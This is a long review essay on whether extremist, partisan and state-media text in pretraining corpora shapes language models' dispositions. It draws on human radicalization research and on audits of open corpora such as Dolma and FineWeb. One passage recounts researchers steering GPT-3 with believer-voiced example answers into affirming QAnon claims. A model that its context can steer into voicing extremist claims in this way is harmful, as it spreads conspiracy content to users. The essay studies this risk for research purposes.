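# What radicalization research suggests about ideological text in language-model training data

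## Training mixtures, model dispositions and radicalization

Large language models are trained on very large collections of human writing, most of it from the web. These collections therefore include party-political argument, state propaganda and the writing of violent extremists. Researchers have only recently begun to test by experiment how much such text shapes what a model later says and does.

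A larger and older body of research, by psychologists, criminologists and political scientists, examines radicalization in people, meaning the changes in belief, feeling and action that move some of them towards political violence. Part of this work concerns how propaganda affects those who see it. The findings may not apply to models, but researchers can use them to predict what will happen when developers change a model's training text, and then test those predictions by experiment.

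### How developers make a model

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable, without checking whether that continuation is true or decent. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares it to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on example conversations and reward the answers they prefer. They can also add continued pretraining, a further round of next-word prediction on text chosen for a particular purpose.

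A pretraining mixture is the set of sources used in pretraining and the share of each. Many developers keep theirs secret. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole mixture behind its Olmo 3 models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they arrived at it. The mixture contains 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent come from web pages, 13.6 percent from academic PDFs and 6.9 percent from code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 percent.

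To arrive at these shares, the team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, repetitive text and languages other than English removed about 85 percent of them, and removing duplicates cut the rest by three quarters. One classifier sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and another scored each page's quality by how closely it resembled explanatory and chat-style writing. The team then trained many tiny models on different mixtures, an experiment known as a data-mixture ablation, to find the proportions that worked best on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The best mixture had a much larger share of science and software text than the web does. Finally, the team repeated the best pages within each topic up to seven times, which is a form of upsampling. None of these steps took political slant into account, so the amount of partisan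 text Olmo 3 learned from, and which side it came from, is a by-product of a search for better test scores.

### Predicting a view without holding it

A model that predicts partisan text well need not lean towards that party. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, whether QAnon, the anonymous source of an American conspiracy theory, was really a military intelligence official. The answer was that there was no evidence for this. Without retraining the model, they then put three question-and-answer pairs in a believer's voice before the same question, and the answer became yes, describing QAnon as a high-level insider exposing the "Deep State". McGuffie and Newhouse took the first or second output for each prompt, so their test shows that the same model can continue a text from either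 side, but doesn't measure how often it does so.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small example of the effect. The training text was an invented encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author, with each article consistent with its author's beliefs. A small network trained on all the articles reproduced the individual types rather than an average of their beliefs. Of the articles it generated, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type author, and the other 36 percent only the remaining type. These shares are close to the equal thirds in the training text, as one would expect if the mixture determines how likely each type is when there is no cue to the author.

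*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of probability. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance, and z the hidden state of the speaker (beliefs, goals, emotions), which the training data never spell out. Then

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) × p(u | z, c)

Here p(z | c) is the probability that a speaker of kind z is talking, and p(u | z, c) is the probability that such a speaker would say u. Extra extremist text might make the model better at imitating an extremist when the context calls for one, which changes p(u | z, c). Or it might make that voice more probable after a neutral question, which changes p(z | c). Only the change in p(z | c) would amount to a new disposition, a tendency to answer or act in a certain way across many prompts and wordings. Studies therefore need to establish which voice a model uses by default,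 and there is little reason to expect all voices to be equally likely. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) points out that the distribution over characters is not uniform, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the political skew of training text and the stance of most base models.

Post-training complicates this, since most people only use the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one particular character, where the base model could play many. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training selects this character from those the model learned in pretraining, and refines it. If they are right, the assistant's values come from the human writing used in pretraining, which is the worry behind *Synthetic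 Persona Pretraining* (2026). If post-training instead builds the assistant largely from scratch, the ideological content of the pretraining mixture should matter much less to users. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They note, for instance, that the features current tools can interpret may come disproportionately from pretraining, which would bias the evidence in their favour.

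### Ideological, partisan, propagandist, extremist, toxic

Ideological text, such as a party programme or a libertarian blog, expresses a shared system of beliefs about how society works and how it ought to work. Partisan text takes the side of one party or camp against another. Propagandist text is published by a state, party or movement to sway opinion in its favour. Its source and purpose define it, and much of it reads like ordinary news. Extremist text justifies or urges violence for a cause, or promotes a movement that does. These categories overlap, and a single pamphlet can belong to all four.

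Toxicity is a matter of tone and includes insults, slurs, obscenity and threats. An obscene quarrel about a video game is toxic but not ideological. Ideological text that isn't toxic is a harder problem for anyone who filters training text. Writing as a believer, GPT-3 also denied that QAnon was anti-Semitic, on the ground that it merely opposed the "Deep State". That sentence contains no abusive language, so a filter for abuse would let it through. Posts on a neo-Nazi forum are often both toxic and extremist, so an experiment that adds them to a training mixture changes tone and ideology together, and its results could reflect either or both.

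### Opinion and action in people

Radicalization researchers long wrote as if extreme belief gradually led to violence. A well-known model from 2005 describes a staircase with a fixed order of floors, from a sense of injustice up to terrorism. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaces the staircase with two pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who are indifferent to a cause, through sympathizers and those who justify violence for it, to those who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in the opinion pyramid does not imply a high place in the action pyramid. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*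 (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) makes much the same distinction between cognitive radicalization, which is support for violence or willingness to use it, and behavioural radicalization, which is actual involvement in violence.

In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) base their case on the observation that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act. In polls, about five percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain called suicide bombing in defence of Islam at least sometimes justified, or some 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who did anything violent. Radical ideas could still be a cause of violence, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never develop it. The better argument is that many people without radical ideas join in violence out of love for a comrade or a wish for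 revenge or status. McCauley and Moskalenko also cite survey scales that separate activist from radical intentions, but this evidence concerns a distinction within the action pyramid and relies on what people say they would do.

The distinction between opinion and action also matters when measuring models. A questionnaire on immigration or gun control measures a model's stance, its closest equivalent to a place in the opinion pyramid, but not what the model does when it runs code or sends messages on a user's behalf. The gap between stance and action may be narrower in models than in people, because a model produces answers and commands by the same process of prediction, but this needs testing.

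### Needs, narratives and networks

In *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (2014), Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues proposed that the wish to matter and be respected is a major force behind violent extremism. The 3N model, which grew out of this proposal, has three parts. Need is a loss of significance after humiliation, failure or exclusion. Narrative is an ideology that identifies the guilty party and makes violence against it morally acceptable. Network is the group that shares the narrative and honours those who act on it.

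*Radicalization Leading to Violence* (2019) tests the chain in four countries. Among 470 Canadians, those who felt more alienated from society expressed more support for political violence, and that support was associated with a wish to join a radical group. Samples from Pakistan and Spain showed the same pattern, and an American experiment that induced a feeling of alienation extended the finding. These studies all measured opinions on a scale, not actions. McCauley and Moskalenko add that a need as general as "significance" is hard to distinguish from the older idea that people get angry when they have less status than they think they deserve.

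More recent work gives need the larger role. Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026) argue in *Socioideology* that need dominates, and they merge narrative and network into a single factor because they think the two are inseparable in practice. Their article is theoretical, with some exploratory regressions. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and tested the twelve strongest known correlates against one another. Three held up throughout: moral justification of violence, obsessive passion for a cause, and a sense of discrimination against one's group. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot establish which of these comes first.

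A model in training receives only the narratives. Text can justify violence, describe humiliation and comradeship, and even record who applauded whom in a forum thread, but the model has lost no job and has no group whose respect it could win back. This difference supports two opposite predictions, and research on people cannot decide between them. If need is the main cause of radicalization in people, extremist text alone should leave a model's default answers roughly unchanged. But need may also determine who pays attention to propaganda. A person without a grievance scrolls past it, whereas every document in the pretraining mixture adjusts the model a little. On that reasoning, text should move a model more easily than it moves a person.

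### Where the comparison breaks

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, concludes in its guide to online radicalization that people play an active role in the process, and that those who seek out violent extremist material seem to be at greater risk than those who come across it by chance. This may be partly because people who seek it out are already inclined towards it. A model has no such inclination when pretraining starts, so experiments on models can isolate the effect of exposure more cleanly, but they resemble human radicalization less.

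| In people | In training | Where the pairing breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: meeting extremist material | Documents of that kind in the mixture | People seek material out, avoid it or argue with it. A model does not choose its text, and training runs through all of it. |
| Dose: how much, how often | The number of tokens of that kind, or their share of the mixture | A person's dose builds up over months of ordinary life, and researchers can often only ask about it. Developers can set a model's dose exactly. |
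| Echo chamber: hearing mostly one side | A mixture, or a round of continued pretraining, in which one side's text dominates | Friends reward agreement and teach distrust of outsiders. A model has no friends, and a mixture on the scale of the web nearly always includes the other side. |
| Counter-speech: text that answers extremist claims | Rebuttals and rival accounts in the mixture | People may dig in or dismiss the speaker. A model has no grievance to defend, but a rebuttal also repeats the claim, and training covers both. |
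| Deradicalization: giving up extremist beliefs | Post-training, or continued pretraining on other text | A programme can offer a person new company and a new way to matter. Developers can do something impossible with people: filter the text and train again from the start. |

Deradicalization differs from disengagement, in which people give up extremist activity but keep their beliefs. McCauley (2020) suggests in *The ABC Model* that efforts to turn people away from violence may work better if they don't also try to change opinions. Post-training could similarly produce an assistant that no longer voices extremist views by default but still would if suitably prompted.

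That leaves four questions for experiments and measurements to answer.

1. Does exposure alone shift a model's dispositions, or does it only improve the imitation of extremists on request?
2. Does the share of such text matter, or the absolute amount? One hundredth of one percent of Olmo 3's mixture is still about 590 million tokens, as much as several thousand books. If share is what counts, ordinary text dilutes the problem away; if amount counts, it does not.
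3. Does one-sidedness matter in its own right, so that the same quantity of partisan text has a different effect when the opposing side's text stands beside it?
4. Does text written to oppose a claim weaken the model's tendency to repeat it, or does it serve as one more repetition?

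## What exposure to extremist material does to people

Most national strategies against radicalization treat the media, especially the internet, as a main source of risk. The research behind that belief is more limited than one might expect. For their 2022 review, Wolfowicz and colleagues screened nearly 48,000 records and found 53 studies that measured the same people's media use and their support for, or participation in, political violence. Only four were experiments. The other 49 were observational, mostly surveys that asked people once what they watched or read and whether they thought, for example, that suicide bombing can be justified. The review excluded tests of counter-messages.

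### One viewing in an experiment

In an experiment of this kind, some participants see material that might radicalize them and others see something neutral. If chance decides who sees which, a later difference between the groups should come from the material. The review expresses that difference as Hedges' g:

g = (mean of the exposed group − mean of the neutral group) / standard deviation within the groups

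with a slight correction for small samples. Across 12 samples and 3,196 people, g was 0.08 for cognitive radicalization, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.19. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a g of 0.08 means that the average person in the exposed group would stand at about the 53rd percentile of the neutral group. The interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect at all.

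One experiment compared violent with neutral political messages, another compared favourable with unfavourable news stories, and a third used clips from action films and footage of a political protest. Only one used openly extremist material, a propaganda video of about six minutes from the Islamic State group (ISIS). Researchers can alter a volunteer's social media feed for weeks, but filling it with ISIS videos would be unethical. The figure of 0.08 therefore applies mostly to heated news and fiction.

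The average also combines samples whose results differed by how the effect size was calculated. In the eight samples for which the original papers reported group means, g was 0.19, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.29. In the other four, the reviewers had to work backwards from regression coefficients and got −0.10. Wolfowicz and colleagues therefore think the overall figure is an underestimate. They may be right, but they noticed the difference only after they had the results, and even 0.19 is a small effect. For participants with an aggressive temperament, the pooled estimate was 0.13, from just four samples.

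### What the surveys add

The surveys instead measure whether people who report more exposure also hold more radical views. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. Between coming across radical content online and cognitive radicalization, meaning radical attitudes, r was 0.24. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one quantity that goes along with variance in the other, so about 6 percent of the variance in radical attitudes goes along with exposure.

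| What people reported | r with cognitive radicalization (95% interval) | r with behavioural radicalization (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.09) | no pooled estimate |
| Time spent online | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.06) | no pooled estimate |
| Coming across radical content online | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Seeking out or engaging with radical content online | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |

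Content seems to matter more than the medium, which seems to matter very little. Among studies of passive exposure, those that asked about radical content found a correlation (r) of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for those that asked about merely violent content, a statistically significant difference. In a smaller comparison of 2,189 young people in Belgium, radical attitudes were more strongly associated with seeking out ISIS and al-Qaeda magazines (0.27 and 0.29) than with seeking out beheading videos (0.16). These figures come from one research group and the magazine estimates are very imprecise, but they suggest that the argument in extremist material may matter more than the gore.

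The behavioural correlations are close to those for some of the best-known risk factors for political violence, such as low self-control (0.28) and deviant friends (0.30). But the figure of 0.23 for passive exposure combines studies that measured exposure to radical content, which found a correlation of 0.17, with studies that measured only how much people used social media. The correlations also differed by type of outcome. Studies that compared terrorists with other people found 0.13, while those in which respondents described their own violence found 0.32, but there were so few studies that this difference could be due to chance.

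### Why the correlations are larger than the experimental effect

Converting the correlation to standard deviations puts the two measures on one scale. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of 2r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations, so an r of 0.24 amounts to about 0.49, which is six times the experimental estimate.

Part of the gap is probably self-selection. People who already lean towards a violent cause look for material about it, and a single survey can't show whether the leaning or the exposure came first. Few people look for such material. According to figures in *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* (2024), 6.8 percent of a British sample had ever sought violent extremist material online. Among Belgian teenagers and young adults, 96.2 percent had never looked for radicalizing material, although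 about half had come across it by accident.

Even accidental exposure to propaganda is not random. People with low self-control report more of it, perhaps because they spend more time online, and low self-control is itself a risk factor for radicalization. People who care about a topic are also more likely to remember having seen something about it. Correlations tend to shrink when studies adjust for such differences. For general media use, the raw correlation with radical attitudes was 0.11, but it was zero in the studies that adjusted for other characteristics. One study in the review followed people over time, accounted for their earlier beliefs, and found no link between exposure and later radical attitudes.

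Interviews with radicalized people are also inconclusive. In some interviews, they attributed their hostility and willingness to use violence to propaganda they had consumed. In another set, imprisoned terrorism offenders insisted that the media had little effect on their own beliefs but a large effect on everyone else's.

The other likely reason for the gap is dose. Six minutes of video is very little next to months of reading, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon would hardly detect a real effect that builds up slowly. These studies can't show how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from dose. The distinction matters for models because pretraining removes selection but keeps the heavy dose. The closest human parallel is heavy exposure that people did not choose, which governments have occasionally imposed on whole populations in ways that let researchers measure the result.

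### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks in its senior high schools, with the stated aim of giving pupils "a correct worldview". The year of the change varied by province. Within a province, pupils who entered high school that year studied only the new books, while those who had entered a year earlier studied only the old ones. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing in *Curriculum and ideology*, for which they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates in 2013. The students came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009.

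Their method is called difference in differences. A simple comparison of students who had the new books with those who had the old ones would confuse the books with age and home province. They therefore estimated

attitude = cohort effect + province effect + β × (1 if new books, 0 if old) + error

The cohort effect controls for whatever all students of one year have in common, and the province effect controls for lasting differences between provinces such as Beijing and Yunnan. β then measures the jump in attitudes that coincides with the new books. About 94 percent of the students picked out the cover of the textbook that the timetable predicted, so the reform reached the classroom on schedule.

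The word "election" appears twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. New passages base the government's authority on the rule of law, warn against "disorderly" political participation, and blame unregulated markets for instability and inequality.

Students who had read the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic but were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets. Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 percent of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who would not otherwise have held a view but adopt it because of the text. The median rate was 8 percent. Earlier research had put the rate for Fox News, the conservative American channel, at 3 to 8 percent.

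The new books hardly changed students' national and ethnic identity and, if anything, moved their attitudes to the environment away from what the government wanted. Students who had used the books were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which fits their distrust of markets, but their political activity was not measurably different, perhaps because students in Beijing have few chances to do anything political. Trust in banks, foreign investors, NGOs and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting.

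The new books shifted the views of students with parents in the Communist Party, and of those who followed foreign media, by about as much as anyone else's, as far as a survey of this size can detect. Both groups held different views from their classmates, and students knew that the Party had an interest in what the books contained, so one might have expected prior attitudes to matter.

Students in this study might have given the answers they thought safe, but 65 percent of them rated their trust in local government at three or below on a five-point scale, which suggests they weren't afraid to be critical. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 18.6 percent of the university's undergraduates took part. When Cantoni and colleagues later persuaded 347 of the students who had not responded to fill in a paper version, the effects went in the same direction on eight of twelve measures.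 The results on trust in officials and on markets held up well, but those on the wisdom of ordinary voters did not. The students also had to learn the books for the university entrance exam. Exam pressure is probably not the whole explanation, though, because students on the science track, for whom the politics paper counted much less, shifted about as much on most measures.

### Radio and schooling in Germany

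German radio offers an unusual test because its political slant reversed within a few years. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without radio access. While the democratic Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. Once Hitler was chancellor, the broadcasts favoured the Nazis, and the effect reversed during the campaign for the last competitive election. This is good evidence against self-selection, because a difference in the sort of voter who lived in radio areas would not explain why the effect changed direction with the programmes.

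Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective in places where anti-Semitism had long been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

Children under the Nazis were exposed to far more extremist material, and from many sources at once. Racial ideology ran through the whole school curriculum and took up 45 of the 105 pages of the official handbook for training the Hitler Youth, which young Germans had to join. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects using two national surveys from 1996 and 2006, with 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They classed respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews.

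Half a century after the Nazi regime fell, committed anti-Semites were more than two and a half times as common among Germans born in the 1930s as among other Germans. Their share was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6 percent found among everyone else. On a broader 1-to-7 scale of anti-Semitic attitudes, the 1930s group scored 0.35 points higher. People born in the 1920s also had worse attitudes on average, though the men in that group were no more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

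As a measure of older prejudice, they used the vote for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Where such parties had won no votes, their estimates put the excess among people born in the 1930s at 4.3 percentage points. Every ten points of vote share added another four, so in a town where a tenth of voters had backed these parties, the excess was a little over eight points. Older prejudice thus roughly doubled the effect there, but indoctrination seems to have worked without it too. (The zero group includes towns where no anti-Semitic party stood, so some of them may have had more prejudice than the votes suggest.)

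Voigtländer and Voth attribute the rise in anti-Semitism among the young to schools and youth organizations. The rise was no larger in towns with more radio sets, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head. This doesn't necessarily contradict the radio study, which measured how adults voted within months of a broadcast. Voigtländer and Voth measured what people who had been children under the Nazis still believed sixty years later, and those children had heard the same message every day at school whether or not their parents owned a radio.

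However, the case for schooling rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Every German child of that age went through the Nazi school system, so there is no comparison group of the same generation. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger, defeat and occupation as children, and comparing birth cohorts can't separate the effects of these experiences from those of the lessons. The Chinese study doesn't have this weakness, because students only a year apart in the same province had different textbooks.

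### Predictions for a model

Text was not the only influence in any of these cases. Pupils also had teachers, exams and classmates, and young Germans had uniforms and a movement that rewarded loyalty. The effect sizes cannot carry over to a language model, because a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is measured against the spread of opinion among students, and a single model has no such spread. Researchers can still test whether the direction and pattern of the effects appear in models.

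1. Sustained exposure should shift a model's default answers, even though the model did not choose the text. This prediction has the best support, from the textbooks and the radio. The shift should be modest, closer to one student in twelve than to a mass conversion. But both cases concern messages with the authority of a state behind them, so they are a better guide to state media in a training mixture than to posts from a neo-Nazi forum.

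2. A brief encounter should do very little. On this view, a handful of extremist documents would leave a model's stance roughly where it was. The evidence is weak, since it consists of four experiments, of which one used real extremist propaganda.

3. Changes should stay close to the subject of the text. The new Chinese textbooks raised trust in officials and left trust in banks alone. This comes from a single check in a single survey, but it is a useful prediction because it could so easily fail. If training on a narrow body of text alters a model's answers on unrelated subjects, then models differ from people in an important way.

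4. The same text should have more effect on a model that already leans in its direction. The German studies support this and the Chinese one does not. They also measure prior attitudes differently, by the history of a town in Germany and by family and media habits in China. A proper test would give identical text to models that earlier training had pushed in different directions.

5. Early lessons should survive later ones. People born in the 1930s lived most of their lives in a society that officially rejected what they had learned as children, and some of them still believed it. If models resemble them, further training on ordinary text would weaken an early bias without removing it. This depends on one comparison between generations, with all the problems described above.

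6. Stance should move more readily than action. The support for this is poor. Chinese students changed their opinions more clearly than their political behaviour, but they had little opportunity to behave differently. In the surveys on radical content, the correlations with violence were about as large as those with attitudes.

Research on people offers almost no guidance on whether the share or the absolute amount of extremist text matters. Criminologists' social learning theory holds that people take up an attitude when a larger proportion of those around them hold it, and also when they encounter it more often, so it supports both answers. When a new textbook replaces an old one, the share and the amount rise together, and none of these studies can separate their effects. A developer can separate them quite easily by keeping the number of extremist documents fixed while adding other documents.

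## Extremist and state-controlled text in open training corpora

Developers can control how much extremist text a model is trained on only if they know how much their corpus contains. The Allen Institute for AI released all three trillion tokens of Dolma, the corpus it built for its earlier OLMo models, so outsiders can check what is in it. The text is in English and comes mostly from web pages, with some Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and code. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of Dolma for extremist writing.

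### Counting extremist documents in Dolma

They drew 200,000 documents and asked four open-weight language models to answer yes or no to whether each one met a given definition of extremism. They tried three definitions. The British government's covers the promotion of a violent, hateful or intolerant ideology that aims to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. J.M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another, which can range from verbal attacks to genocide. Alex Schmid's definition is a long list of traits, such as being antidemocratic, fanatical and more willing to use violence than persuasion. A fourth prompt contained all three definitions and asked whether the text met any of them. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then rechecked every document that any of the four models had flagged.

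The table gives the number of documents each model flagged and, in brackets, how many of those GPT-4o mini confirmed.

| Model | UK | Berger | Schmid | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) |

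Llama 3.3 flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under any of the three definitions, although the second count should include the first. Nikolaev and Mattheis consider it unreliable. The other three models differ widely in what they flagged, but the confirmed totals in the last column are fairly close. All the confirmed figures depend on one small model's judgement, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

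Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. Ten were extremist, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Two of the right-wing documents called openly for violence. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The remaining 14 included four news reports, four violent or fiercely partisan texts that weren't extremist, and four political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world that Mattheis couldn't place without more context. One of the last two tried to make extreme ideas seem normal, and the other was harmless.

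So about half of the texts were extremist or hateful. Half of Gemma's 217 confirmed documents is roughly 100, or 1 in 2,000 of the sample. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that Dolma has about 5 billion documents excluding code, which would mean 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. To allow for a possible tenfold overcount, they put the total in the hundreds of thousands. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper documenting the corpus, lists about 4.2 billion documents excluding code, which would reduce the 2.5 million to 2.1 million.

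A count of about 100 rare documents has a standard error of √100 = 10, so another random sample would usually give between 80 and 120. Reading only 30 texts adds a larger uncertainty. With 16 hits in 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 percent (the 95 percent interval), or 78 to 151 of the 217 documents. Excluding hate speech lowers the best estimate to 72, with a range of 42 to 111. These ranges assume that Mattheis coded the texts correctly, and no second expert coded them. Still, a tenfold overcount would require much larger errors than these. Even 42 documents in 200,000 would mean close to 900,000 in the whole corpus.

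The figure may also be too low. Nobody rechecked the documents that the models rejected, which is why Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound. Soldaini and colleagues had also already run a hate-speech classifier over the web pages and deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold, so the audit covered only what was left. Because that filter worked on single sentences, it could remove the insults from a page but keep the argument.

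At Dolma's average length of 700 tokens, two million documents would amount to about 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.05 percent of the corpus. Nikolaev and Mattheis measured how common these documents are but did not train a model, so their audit can't show how the documents affect one, or whether the effect depends on the number of tokens or their share of the corpus.

### Defining extremism for a classifier

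Mattheis judged only 16 of the 30 texts to be extremist, even after two rounds of automatic checking, partly because the standards differ. Mattheis counted a text as extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist figures or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory, but none of the three definitions requires quite that. For example, four of the ten texts from Berger's definition were hate speech. They count as misses, although the definition arguably covers them because it includes verbal attacks on an out-group.

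The UK definition yielded five extremist texts and no plain hate speech, while Berger's yielded two extremist texts and Schmid's yielded three. With ten texts per definition, these differences could easily be chance. The overlaps between the full sets are better evidence. Of the 195 documents that Gemma 4 flagged under the UK definition, 154 also met Schmid's, so the two are close in practice. Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition, and only about half of those met the UK one. A developer who filtered with Berger's definition would therefore remove a good deal of text that the UK definition leaves in, much of it probably hostile talk about other groups with no political programme.

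The audit's prompt also gave the core UK definition without its accompanying guidance. The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) is meant to help departments decide which people and organisations to deal with. It tells officials to look first at intention and then, if that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months. It also explains that "intolerance" means an actively repressive approach, not just strong dislike. The prompt left this out and instructed the models to ignore the source and the author, though a classifier that reads one web page couldn't identify a pattern of behaviour anyway. *New UK Definition of Extremism* criticises even the full definition, objecting that its terms include groups one wouldn't normally associate with extremism.

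Some of the texts fall close to the line between extremist and acceptable. One urged Americans to overthrow a government it said was plotting to enslave them, and Mattheis coded it as right-wing extremist. Another warned the very rich that a bloody revolution was inevitable if they went on denying people choices at the ballot box. Mattheis judged it acceptable as training data, presumably because it predicts violence without calling for it. A third text contained no call for violence but was also coded as right-wing extremist. It promoted a book that blames majority rule for South Africa's decline after apartheid.

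News reports cause a different problem because there are so many of them. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort three million pages from three web corpora, separating pages that promote something harmful from pages that only discuss it. In FineWeb, a large cleaned corpus, 0.3 percent of pages promoted hate or violence and 3.5 percent discussed it. At those rates, a classifier that mistook one discussion in twenty for promotion would produce more than half as many false alarms as there are real cases. On pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 61 percent of those that promoted hate or violence, and about a quarter of the pages it put in that category didn't belong there. Mendu and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to news reports.

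They also measured "ideological harm", which covers political radicalization, conspiracy theories and health disinformation. It made up 0.2 percent of pages in the raw web crawl and 0.6 percent in FineWeb. Cleaning seems to have raised the share, probably because it removes shopping pages and other clutter but keeps well-written conspiracy theories. Both figures are well above the Dolma audit's 1 in 2,000, but they don't contradict it because the category is much broader.

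*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxic language in C4, a web corpus whose makers had removed pages containing words from a blocklist. It found toxic language in 0.01 percent of documents using a list of offensive terms and in 5.75 percent using a trained classifier. Prevalence figures from different studies are therefore hardly comparable unless the studies use the same definition and method.

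### Missing jihadists and scattered websites

None of the 30 texts was jihadist propaganda, and only one news story concerned jihadist terrorists. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms have been stricter about jihadist material because official lists of banned terrorist organisations consist largely of jihadist groups. Less of it would then stay online for crawlers to collect. This explanation is plausible, but ten extremist texts are too few to support it. If a tenth of the extremist documents in Dolma were jihadist, a random ten would include none about a third of the time. Dolma is also an English corpus, so any propaganda in Arabic had been excluded before the audit.

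The extremist and hateful texts all came from different websites. One came from a white nationalist blog, but others came from a satirical encyclopedia, a newsletter service and an archive where investigative journalists publish leaked chats from extremist groups. Most of these sites had only one or two pages in the sample, so blocking them one by one would remove very little, and blocking the newsletter service would remove many harmless newsletters. A few sites are large enough to be worth blocking. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, had five pages in the sample, which suggests roughly 100,000 in all of Dolma.

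Blocklists also perform badly on propaganda. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, had coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and decide whether each supported a recurring Kremlin narrative, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. A merged list of known propaganda sites caught only 35 percent of the supporting documents. Of those it missed, 69 percent were on sites such as mainstream news outlets and government pages. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* which argued that sanctions were failing against Russia and hurting Europe.

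It isn't obvious that a filter should remove that commentary. People can think sanctions are a mistake without being influenced by Moscow, and a label for "supports the narrative" can't distinguish them from propagandists. Still, reading a document's text works better than checking its web address. GPT-5.4, the best model in the comparison, found 69 percent of the supporting documents, and 73 percent of the documents it flagged did support the narrative. Smaller models tended to treat any document on the topic as an endorsement. The human coders made the same mistake. When two of them disagreed, a third usually decided that the document did not support the narrative.

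### State media in 114 languages

State media text can be identified by its publisher. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched outlets in a state media database to their websites, then extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, finding 118 million articles. Their definition of "state media" includes both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets whose editorial line a government controls. The articles include football reports and album news as well as politics.

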